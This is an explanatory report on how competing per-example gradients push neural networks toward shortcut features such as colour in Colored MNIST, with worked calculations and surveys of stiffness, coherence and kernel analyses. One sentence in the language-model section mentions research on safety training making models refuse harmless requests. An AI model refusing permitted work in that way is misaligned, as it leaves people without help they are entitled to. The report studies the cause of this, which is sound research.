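# How gradient competition leads neural networks to rely on shortcuts instead of core features

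## What does it mean for a network to learn a shortcut instead of the core feature?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a model gets its training examples right by relying on a cue that only tends to accompany the correct answer. The model does well on tests that resemble its training data, but badly where the cue no longer predicts the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. Image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture fail on cows at a beach, because grass was nearly always present in the training photographs. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia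 at each hospital to make its predictions.

The cow was in the picture too, so the network could in principle have learned to recognize the cow. There are several possible explanations for why training so often leads a network to rely on the grass instead. This report examines one of them, which concerns how individual examples affect the network's weights during training.

### Training in brief

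A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, through layers of simple units (neurons) to produce an output. For a task with two classes, the output can be a single number f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The correct answer, or label, is y = +1 or y = −1.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common choice is squared error, ½(y − f(x))² for each example, averaged over the training set. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Taken together these entries form a direction in the space of all possible weights, the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. A training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

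new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Nothing in the formula refers to cows or grass, so the weights can change in any way that lowers the loss.

The gradient for the whole training set is the average of the gradients for the individual examples, called per-sample gradients. Examples are said to "compete" when their gradients point in conflicting directions, since they all act on the same weights and each step follows the average. Full-batch training computes each step from all the examples. Mini-batch training uses a small random group, such as 128 examples, so the average varies from step to step depending on which examples are drawn.

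### The running case: coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Binary Colored MNIST has red or green digits instead, and the task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, made 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green.

In this example, the digit's shape is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the correct label in any setting. Colour is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Of the 10,000 training images, 9,000 are shortcut-consistent, meaning that colour predicts the correct label. The other 1,000, each a green 3 or a red 7, are shortcut-conflicting, meaning that colour predicts the wrong label.

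Suppose a network learns only the rule "green means 5 or above". It classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, where guessing would get 5,000, and its loss has fallen substantially. Testing it on images held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because researchers normally split their data into training and test sets at random. Both sets then follow the same distribution (the test set is i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed), so colour also matches the label in about 90% of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of stars and moons whose position in the frame was correlated with their class. At least three rules solve both the training set and an i.i.d. test set: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. A plain fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes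 were moved elsewhere.

Only out-of-distribution (OOD) data, test data from a different distribution than the training data, can distinguish such rules. For the coloured digits, the obvious test is to swap red and green. The colour rule then misclassifies every image it used to classify correctly, and accuracy drops from 90% to 10%. This is far below chance because the network still applies the same rule consistently, and that rule now gives the wrong label for most images.

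Trained networks' accuracy comes close to this arithmetic. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% with the colours reversed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits of input, one for the digit group and one for the colour. In this version, the ordinary predictor is wrong exactly 90% of the time after the reversal.

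The original version differs from the running case in how well shape predicts the label. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect shape recognition could give only 75% accuracy, while colour matched the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other. Colour was the better predictor, so any method that only minimises training error should lead a network to use it. In the version of Li and colleagues, shape always matches the label. No colour-based rule can fit the data better than shape does, so if a network still relies on colour, the reason must be how training gets from its starting weights to its final ones.

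A perfect training score is no evidence that a network has learned the core feature. Large networks often reach 100% accuracy on their training images. A network using only colour could not do this, because it would give a red 2 and a red 7 the same answer. But it can learn to classify the 1,000 conflicting images correctly by memorising their incidental details instead of learning shapes.

### Three definitions of a shortcut

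Researchers define shortcuts in at least three ways, and the definitions do not pick out the same features.

The definition used above comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who say that a shortcut works on i.i.d. data but fails when the distribution shifts. This is easy to test, but whether something counts as a shortcut depends on which shift one considers. Geirhos and colleagues themselves remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, if cows and grass always appeared together, grass would be a good way to find cows.

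A causal definition is meant to improve on this by explaining why the cue fails. It defines a shortcut as a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and which therefore becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. Li and colleagues trace this definition to a 2022 paper by David Bellamy, Miguel Hernán and Andrew Beam. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y, with random noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both has a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. When σ² = 10, these are about 0.09 and 0.91; when σ² = 20, they are about 0.05 and 0.95. In both cases the prediction relies mostly on X₂, which is an effect of Y, and the best coefficients change with σ². The best linear prediction from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 for any σ².

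The distinction is clear in this example because the causal directions are known. In other cases, classifying features by whether they cause the outcome can give the wrong answer. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness* (2024) treats one case in which a confounder links the shortcut variable to the outcome and another in which the shortcut variable directly causes the outcome. The causal direction can also be unclear, as it is for handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two imaginary students discuss this problem. One reports a lecture by a Professor Schölkopf, who held that the pixels are an effect of what the writer intended to draw. The other rejects that view for most labelled data, because a human annotator chose the label after looking at the image, so the pixels cause the label.

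The third definition equates shortcuts with brittle features. It draws on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still make a network err. It treats a feature as a function f of the input and calls it useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning that y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small change to the input can reverse the correlation.

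This view is partly right, but it fits the running case badly. Turning a red digit green takes a large change to the pixels, so colour would count as robust even though it is the textbook shortcut. Non-robust features can also generalise well to ordinary test data. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images slightly so that a standard network would assign them to another class, then relabelled them with that class. The new labels all looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on them still reached good accuracy on the original, unmodified test images. Some adversarial examples also don't involve a feature at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

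Of the three definitions, failure under a shift is the most useful for studying how training leads a network to rely on one cue over another. In Colored MNIST, the experimenter sets both the task and the shift, so neither is open to dispute, as they can be with photographs and X-rays.

### Measuring how far a model follows the shortcut

To make their definition precise enough for proofs, Li and colleagues require a feature to take exactly as many values as there are classes, such as two colours for two groups of digits. Two inputs share the value of a core feature exactly when they share a label. Whether another feature is a shortcut depends on how it compares with the core feature for a given model.

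The comparison uses pairs of images. Take first all pairs that differ in colour and agree in digit group, then all pairs that agree in colour and differ in digit group. For each collection compute

S = (share of pairs that get the same prediction) − (share of pairs that have the same label)

and write S_colour for the result on the pairs that differ in colour, S_digit for the result on the pairs that differ in digit group. Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if S_colour is smaller than S_digit, and the shortcut bias is (S_digit − S_colour)/2. A model that goes purely by colour separates every pair of the first collection, though the labels agree, which gives S_colour = −1. It lumps together every pair of the second, though the labels differ, which gives S_digit = 1. Its bias is 1. A model that goes purely by shape gets 0 on both counts and has a bias of 0.

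Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to any other feature, and that some shortcut exists whenever a model's accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second result is weaker than it sounds because the proof takes the model's own output as the feature, so any error, even one with no recognisable cue behind it, counts as reliance on a shortcut. They write that a shortcut should be easy to learn as well as misleading, but their formal definition leaves out ease of learning, which has to come from the analysis of training.

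Experiments can use a simpler measure, the share of conflicting examples on which the model follows the shortcut. With two classes, this is the error rate on those examples. It equals the pairwise measure if the model is right on every consistent example and the two classes are equally common, both overall and among the conflicting examples. To see why, let b be the share of conflicting images on which the model follows colour. If two images share a digit group but differ in colour, one is consistent and the other conflicting. The model gives them the same prediction only if it gets the conflicting one right, so S_colour = −b. If two images share a colour but come from different digit groups, one is again consistent and the other conflicting, but the model gives them the same prediction only if it gets the conflicting one wrong. So S_digit = b, and half the difference, (S_digit − S_colour)/2,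 is also b.

Under the same conditions, accuracy on any mixture of images is 1 − c·b, where c is the share of conflicting images in the mixture. That makes it plain how much an average can hide:

| Shortcut bias b | Accuracy with training colours (c = 0.1) | Accuracy with colours swapped (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 82% |

A change that raises accuracy only from 93% to 98% on an ordinary test raises it by 45 points after the swap. The conflicting images used to measure this must be new to the network, because memorised images would make the bias look smaller than it is.

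### The mechanism in outline

Suppose that one subset of the network's neurons and weights computes colour and another computes shape. Li and colleagues call such subsets subnetworks, and assume this division to build their theory. Early in training, the colour subnetwork receives most of the update. Nine in ten images produce gradients that favour the rule "red means low, green means high", and these gradients add up. The resulting steps do little for examples that need the core feature, or make their predictions worse, as happens with a red 7 when a step strengthens the colour rule. An example's payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update, so the red 7's payoff from such a step is negative. Shape agrees with the label in all ten images, so the number of images that agree with each feature can't fully explain why colour receives most of the update. Colour must also be easier for the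 first gradient steps to pick up.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases in which the most frequent features in a dataset keep a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined the effect and proved it in a simplified setting. Li, Gai and Zhang later described it in terms of subnetworks and payoffs, with training examples as the players in an evolutionary game.

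## How does a training step for one example help or hurt another?

A training step computed from one example changes weights that the network also uses for other examples, so it changes their losses too. For small steps, we can estimate the change in another example's loss from the dot product of the two examples' gradients.

Write ℓ_j for the loss on example j and g_j for its per-sample gradient. If the weights move by a small amount d, ℓ_j changes by about g_j · d, which multiplies each weight's movement by the slope of the loss in that weight and adds up the results. A step on example i alone moves the weights by d = −η g_i, where η is the learning rate. Therefore

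change in ℓ_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j)

The neglected terms shrink in proportion to η². The step for i also lowers the loss on j if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. When i and j are the same example, the dot product is the squared length of g_i, so a small enough step always lowers that example's loss. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) derived the identity in this form and used it to measure how examples affect one another.

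The relation is symmetric. A step on a red 2 sets back a red 7 by as much as a step on the red 7 sets back the red 2. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for models that process both text and images. The imbalance between the two digits comes from numbers. A full-batch step follows the average gradient ḡ, so an example's payoff is

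payoff of j ≈ η (ḡ · g_j)

A full-batch gradient step with learning rate η lowers example j's loss by about η times the average dot product between j's gradient and each training example's gradient, including its own. Nine in ten of the coloured digits fit the colour rule, so this average is higher for a red 2, which fits the rule, than for a red 7, which breaks it.

### Error term and tangent feature

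The chain rule splits each gradient into two factors:

g_i = e_i × t_i

The error term e_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output f(x_i), and it measures how wrong that output is. The tangent feature t_i is the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to the weights, and it measures how strongly each weight affects the output.

With squared error, e_i is f(x_i) − y_i. Classifiers more often use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y·f(x) is the margin, positive when the example is classified correctly. Its error term has size 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. With both factors in place, the identity becomes

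change in ℓ_j ≈ −η × e_i e_j × (t_i · t_j)

Under the logistic loss, the error terms of two examples have the same sign if their labels agree and opposite signs if their labels differ. When the tangent features of two images align, a training step on one therefore helps the other if they share a label and hurts it if they don't. For example, the outputs for a red 2 and a red 7 both depend on the weights that compute colour, but training pushes one output down and the other up. The size of the effect also depends on the errors. Once the network fits the red 2 well, the error term for that image is close to zero, so training on it has little effect on any other image.

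Li and colleagues treat an example's tangent feature as its strategy, and define the strategy's payoff in terms of how the feature aligns with the update. Whether a training step for one example helps or hurts another also depends on their error terms, because two examples can have nearly the same tangent feature but need opposite changes.

For networks with one output per class, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes the change that a training step on one example causes in another's log-probabilities as a product of three matrices. One accounts for probabilities having to sum to 1, another contains the dot products of tangent features (the empirical neural tangent kernel), and the third contains the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. In Ren's example, a single, deliberately large step on a handwritten 4 raised the probability of "4" for an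 image of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changed the predictions for a 0.

### Two steps worked by hand

A simple case is a model with two weights and output f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the shortcut and x₂ the core feature. It is trained with the logistic loss, starting from zero weights, with η = 1. In a linear model the tangent feature is the input, so each example's effect depends only on its label times its input, yx. Here yx is (2, 1) for 90% of the examples and (−2, 1) for the other 10%. The core feature agrees with the label in every example, while the shortcut is twice as large but has the wrong sign in the minority.

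At the start every margin is 0, every loss is log 2 = 0.693, and every error term has size 0.5. The first step is

0.9 × 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (0.8, 0.5)

The weights started at zero, so these are also the new weights. The majority's margin is now 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1, and its loss drops to 0.116. The minority's margin is −2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = −1.1, and its loss doubles to 1.387.

The identity correctly predicts the sign of both changes in loss. Two gradients have a dot product of 1.25 if they come from the same group and −0.75 if they come from different groups. The predicted drop in loss is therefore 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 1.05 for the majority and 0.1 × 1.25 − 0.9 × 0.75 = −0.55 for the minority, meaning the minority's loss rises. The actual drops are 0.578 and −0.694. The predicted sizes are off because η = 1 is a large step, and a loss of 0.693 can't fall by 1.05. At η =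 0.1, the predicted drops are 0.105 and −0.055, and the actual drops are 0.099 and −0.057.

By the second step the error terms have moved far apart, to 0.109 for the majority and 0.750 for the minority. The update is now

0.9 × 0.109 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × 0.750 × (−2, 1) ≈ (0.046, 0.173)

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut weight | 0 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Core weight | 0 | 0.500 | 0.673 |
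| Majority loss | 0.693 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| Minority loss | 0.693 | 1.387 | 1.328 |
| Majority error term | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| Minority error term | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.735 |

The first step shows early dominance. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.243, so training appears to be going well, but the loss rises for one example in ten. The shortcut gets ahead here because it is both common and large. If the shortcut coordinate had size 1 instead of 2, the first step would be (0.4, 0.5), so the core weight would be larger and the minority would benefit from the start.

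In the second step, the minority has more influence on the gradient than in the first, because it supplies 43% of the total error despite being only 10% of the data. The majority pushes the shortcut weight up with a strength of 0.196 and the minority pushes it down with a strength of 0.150, so the two mostly cancel. Both groups push the core weight in the same direction. With further training, the shortcut weight peaks at 0.854 after the third step and then shrinks, and the model first classifies the minority correctly after the ninth step.

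*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves the same pattern in a more general setting, where each example has its own strengths of core and shortcut signal. The margins of majority examples always decelerate, while a minority example's margin accelerates if its shortcut term outweighs its core term. In the worked example, the majority's margin rises by 2.1 and then by 0.27, while the minority's falls by 1.1 and then rises by 0.08.

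### What a linear model leaves out

The minority recovers in this example because the model has just two weights, so it can lower the minority's loss only by strengthening the core weight or weakening the shortcut weight. A large network can also lower that loss by memorising the minority examples.

Memorising can be added to this example by giving each training image a private coordinate, with value p on that image and 0 on all others. At the second step, the private weight adds about 0.750 × p²/n to a minority image's margin, where n is the number of training images, and the two shared weights add 0.081. Memorising is therefore faster only if p exceeds about 33 with 10,000 images, or about 3.3 with 100. Both kinds of weight lower the training loss, but the private weight does not help classify a red 7 outside the training set.

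*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) uses a similar toy problem. Each of four training examples has one feature of its own and one feature that all four share. The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared feature as on each individual feature, so the model learns to rely mainly on the shared one. Without the shared feature, the same model fits each example using that example's own feature.

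*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applied a fixed perturbation to the inputs of fully trained models. Predictions flipped far more often on examples that conflicted with the shortcut than on examples that followed it, even though the two groups could no longer be told apart by their loss. Kumar attributes this to the network using a shared rule for the consistent examples and fitting the others through configurations specific to individual inputs. The method was also tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which a land or water background is the shortcut. Rebalancing the training data with the fragile examples, those whose predictions flipped easily, raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst) from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. Fragility is indirect evidence of memorisation, since an example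 could also be fragile because it lies close to the decision boundary.

A linear model's tangent features are fixed, whereas those of a deep network change as it trains. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight in their toy model with a product of two weights, u × w. The gradient for u is then proportional to w, and vice versa, so the more a feature's weight has grown, the faster it grows. The shared feature's advantage increased exponentially instead of staying at four to one. In their example the shared feature is the one worth learning, but the same feedback would amplify a shortcut whose weight grew first.

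### Stiffness and coherence

Fort and colleagues measured alignment by training a network to a chosen point, freezing it, and comparing the gradients g_i and g_j of pairs of images. They typically used about 500 images for a ten-class task. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the dot product g_i · g_j. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

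In a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a step for one image initially helped only other images of the same class. Fort and colleagues suggested that the network might be picking up crude features that a class shares, such as overall intensity or average colour. Stiffness between classes then rose too, and stiffness both within and between classes fell towards zero once the network began to overfit. On CIFAR-100, which sorts photographs into 100 classes, stiffness was higher between related classes than between unrelated ones, although the training labels did not show which classes were related.

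Researchers have taken higher stiffness as a sign that a network is learning features that generalise. This is reasonable when the test data resemble the training data, but a feature such as average colour can be a shortcut. In the worked example, two randomly chosen gradients have an average cosine of 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × (−0.6) = 0.71 when the step favours the shortcut. Stiffness measures how far examples agree, regardless of which feature they agree on, so telling the features apart requires comparing shortcut-consistent examples with conflicting ones.

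Chatterjee and Zielinski's measure is called coherence, written α. It divides the loss reduction from one common step by the reduction that would be possible if every example could take its own step:

α = |ḡ|² / (average of |g_i|²)

For m gradients, α is 1 if they are all identical and 1/m if they are all perpendicular to one another, so mα can be read as the number of examples that an average example helps, including itself.

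As ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs, mα measured on samples of 50,000 images began near 1, peaked at about 40, stayed around 20 while most of the loss came down, and returned to about 1 at the end. When random pixels replaced the photographs, the network still fitted its training data, but mα usually stayed below 5. Averaging mα over a whole network can be misleading. In AlexNet, an older architecture, mα also reached 40 on random images because later layers had high coherence, even though the first layer, at about 1, appeared to be memorising.

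They also split ImageNet into images that a ResNet-50 learns early and those it learns late. The early images had higher coherence as a group. But when the network was trained on one image at a time, it took about as many steps to fit a late image as an early one. This suggests that an image was easy largely because of the other images in the training set. The experiment did not involve a known shortcut, but it supports the idea that a red 7 can be hard to learn because of the red 2s in the training set, even if the image is not difficult in itself.

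Their proposed remedy for memorisation shows the idea's limits in dealing with shortcuts. They replaced the average gradient with a median, which removes directions found in only a few examples' gradients. On a version of ImageNet in which half the images were noise, this let a network learn the real images without memorising the noise. In the worked example, however, a coordinate-by-coordinate median is exactly the majority's gradient, so every step would follow (2, 1) and the minority's margin would fall indefinitely.

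### Why the size of a gradient matters

The cosine has a fixed scale, from −1 to 1, but it ignores the lengths of the gradients. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) objected that this gives an example with a tiny gradient as much weight as one with a large gradient. They proposed dividing the average dot product by the square of the average gradient length instead. Their measure tracked test accuracy as they increased the scale of a network's initial weights. At large scales, gradients within a class were no longer aligned, and some networks fitted every training image but performed at chance on new ones.

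The average cosine can stay the same even when the update changes direction. In the worked example, the update turns from the shortcut towards the core between the first step and the second, but the average cosine is 0.71 before both. This is because the model is linear, so training changes only the length of each example's gradient, not its direction. Over the same interval, α falls from 0.71 to 0.10, and Mehta and colleagues' measure falls from 0.71 to 0.21.

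A related measure, local elasticity, is how far a training step on one example moves the prediction for another, divided by how far it moves the prediction for the first. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) refined the measure for classifiers with several classes and found, as with stiffness, that influence is stronger within a class than between classes. Local elasticity compares only the sizes of the changes, so it doesn't show whether the other example's prediction got better or worse.

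The cosine is useful for comparing gradient directions in language models, where gradient length also depends on things that have little to do with learning. *Grad Detect* (2026), which detects false statements by language models from their gradients, uses the cosine because a text's length and vocabulary both affect gradient size. But calculating how much a training step for one example helps or hurts another also requires the gradient lengths.

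### Measurements in language models

In a language model each token, a word or part of a word, has its own loss, so tokens can compete as images do. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) measures how much of the improvement on some tokens is cancelled by deterioration on others:

D = 1 − |sum of the loss changes| / (sum of their sizes)

D is 0 if all losses move in the same direction and approaches 1 if increases and decreases cancel, a condition the paper calls zero-sum learning. The paper applies the same formula to gradients, one weight at a time. In the worked example, D for the losses is 0.24 in the first step and 0 in the second, when both groups improve. D for the gradients on the shortcut weight rises from 0.20 to 0.87, so gradients can strongly oppose each other on one weight even during a step that improves both groups.

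Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the split into error and similarity to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples. They used it to propose why a model sometimes answers question A falsely, with phrases or facts from the training response to question B. As with the handwritten 4 and 9, learning an answer for one input also makes it more likely for similar inputs. They also analysed direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Running it for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely, which they attribute to a "squeezing effect" caused by training the model to make rejected answers less likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same split to study why safety training can make models refuse harmless requests, simplifying the problem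 to the first token of each response.

Ren's thesis also tracks influence over many steps, in a small network trained on artificial data with three classes. Some examples had labels that disagreed with those of their neighbours. The network first moved its predictions for these examples towards the neighbours' class, then towards the given label. This happened for the same reason as in the worked example. Neighbours with large errors dominate at first, and their influence fades once the network fits them. In Ren's case the neighbours were right and the odd label was usually wrong, but with a shortcut the example's own label is correct and the early pull leads away from it.

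Measured cosines in large models are often tiny. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports values of about 0.006 across all parameters, even where gradients were meaningfully correlated with the effect under study. The paper compared gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its original weights, but cosines between the gradients of two examples tend to be small too, because vectors with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Restricting the comparison to the weights that safety training had changed most raised the cosine in one layer from 0.029 to 0.119, but the correlation with the effect was no stronger (0.41, compared with 0.50 without the restriction).

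A small cosine can matter because thousands of examples contribute to the average. If the gradients of m examples have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of c, then mα = 1 + (m − 1)c. Chatterjee and Zielinski's peak of 40 in a sample of 50,000 would correspond to an average cosine of 0.0008.

Noise in individual gradients lowers the measured values further. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) corrects for this when comparing two datasets. It takes 64 examples from each, averages the cosines between gradients from different datasets, and divides by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. If each gradient is a signal shared across its dataset plus independent noise, this recovers the alignment of the two signals. The paper also separates the influence of format from that of content by keeping a benchmark's questions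 fixed and changing the form of the answers. This matters for shortcuts because two examples can have similar gradients when their answers look alike.

Payoff is easier to measure than alignment because it requires only the loss on each example before and after training. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure it over a full pass through the data while fine-tuning language models on worked solutions, including incorrect ones. They then give more weight to examples whose loss fell little, because they reason that the model has not learned them sufficiently. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved results outside the training domain by 5.51% compared with training on correct solutions only. But a low payoff can have more than one cause. In the first step of the worked example, the minority has the lower payoff because its loss rises. In the second step, the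 majority has the lower payoff, 0.026 against 0.060, because the model already fits it well.

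## Why does the shortcut usually get ahead first?

A network may learn a shortcut first because the shortcut accounts for more of the variation in the input or requires a simpler function. Agreement with the label can't by itself explain why the network learns colour first, since shape matches the label more often.

In the two-weight model from the previous section, a shortcut can make up for weaker agreement with the label by being larger. The first training step moves each weight in proportion to the average of label times feature. For a feature of size s that agrees with the label in a share q of the examples, that average is s(2q − 1). Here 2q − 1 is the feature's correlation with the label, which is 0 at 50% agreement, 0.8 at 90% and 1 for the core feature. If the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, its weight grows more than the core feature's in the first step when the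 shortcut is more than 1.25 times as large. At 60% agreement, it would have to be more than five times as large.

### Features that account for more of the input

In a neural network, tangent features take over the role that size plays in the two-weight model. Let K be the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of dot products t_i · t_j. Under squared error, a small step changes the outputs on the training set by

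change in f ≈ −η K (f − y)

with the averaging over examples absorbed into η. In very wide networks K hardly changes during training. Each eigenvector of K is then a pattern of outputs across the training set that develops independently of the others, and the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt). The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, provided the labels contain them. Overall brightness may vary a great deal between images, but if it is unrelated to the label, there is no error along that pattern to remove.

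In the two-weight model, the average of x₁² is 4, the average of x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is 1.6. The matrix of these averages has eigenvalues 4.69 and 0.31, and its leading direction is (0.92, 0.40), which is mostly along the shortcut weight. The best weights under squared error are (0, 1), which put no weight on the shortcut. But training approaches the part of this solution along the leading direction, (0.36, 0.16), about 15 times faster than the rest. With those weights, the minority's margin is −0.57. The shortcut weight returns to zero only as training fits the slower direction.

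Li and colleagues connect the kernel of an untrained network to the raw data. They consider a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If all inputs have length 1, each entry of the kernel depends only on u, the dot product of the two inputs, and they approximate it by

(3/4π)u² + ½u + 1/(2π)

The middle term is half the matrix of dot products between inputs. The leading eigenvectors of that matrix correspond to the data's principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most. Li and colleagues bound the angle between the leading eigenvectors of the data matrix and those of the kernel:

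sin(angle) ≤ (3/2π) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ²) / δ

N is the number of examples, ρ is the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs, and δ is the gap between the last eigenvalue counted as leading and the next one. When the angle is small, the cues that dominate the data also dominate the first updates.

For real images the bound is too loose to guarantee this. A large dataset usually contains some nearly identical pairs, so ρ is close to 1. The right-hand side is then below 1 only if δ exceeds about 0.48N, which is nearly half the sum of all the eigenvalues, N. The evidence for Colored MNIST therefore comes from measurements. Li and colleagues projected the images onto their first two principal components, did the same with the untrained network's tangent features, and found that both projections largely preserved colour.

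They also measured how much of the variance in the images each grouping explains. The difference between red and green accounts for 25.43%, and the difference between low and high digits for 16.61%. These figures understate colour's advantage because colour matches the digit class in 90% of images, so splitting the images by class also mostly splits them by colour. Colour and class have a correlation of 0.8, so the colour difference alone would give the class split 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%. Nearly all of the 16.61% therefore comes from colour, and shape accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

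Noise can widen the gap further. A second theorem from Li and colleagues describes a data matrix made of a few signal components plus random noise of scale σ. If a component's strength β is at most σ, the corresponding eigenvector of the noisy matrix is almost unrelated to the component's true direction. If β > σ, the squared overlap between the two approaches 1 − σ²/β². Suppose the shortcut has strength 3 and the core feature 1.5. At σ = 1 the squared overlaps are 0.89 and 0.56. At σ = 2 they are 0.56 and 0, so the shortcut can still be detected but the core feature can't. Consistent with this, adding Gaussian noise to the coloured digits increased the network's shortcut bias. However, the theorem adds noise to the matrix of dot products, not to the pixels, so it can't be used to predict how much noise would hide the core feature in a given set of images.

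In the kernel account, frequency and variance are partly the same cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a linear network trained on clustered data. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction grows with the cluster's share of the data times the squared length of its centre. Making a cluster more common therefore has a similar effect to making its features larger. The analysis also shows why a red 7 is hard to separate from a red 2. When two clusters have nearly the same centre, the direction that distinguishes them has a small eigenvalue, so the network learns it slowly.

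### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Colour in Colored MNIST is common, prominent and simple, so we can't tell from that dataset which of these properties matters. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data in which they could vary two properties of a feature independently. Predictivity is how often the sign of the feature matches the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

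Each of their examples starts from two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Both come from bell curves centred on +μ or −μ, depending on the label. Each number is then multiplied by a size α and placed along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Core predictivity stayed at 0.9 while shortcut predictivity ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.9, and the shortcut was at least as large as the core feature. After training networks on 3,200 examples, Hermann and colleagues tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. (This is a different measure from the one Li and colleagues use.)

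When the shortcut and the core feature both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53 toward the shortcut. With a shortcut 64 times the size of the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85, the bias increased with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce it.

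The result for linear models does not conflict with the two-weight model, in which a large shortcut gets ahead without any nonlinearity. Hermann and colleagues measured what models rely on after training, and by then a linear model can have reversed the shortcut's early lead, as the two-weight model does.

Their theory uses the same kernel approach. In a very wide two-layer linear network, reliance on a feature does not depend on its size, but in a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product of size and μ has more influence. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28, 0.85 to μ = 1.04, and 0.6 to μ = 0.25. To match the influence of a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs to be only 1.24 times as large, and one with a predictivity of 0.6 about five times as large. This resembles the trade-off in the first step of the two-weight model,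 where size is multiplied by correlation.

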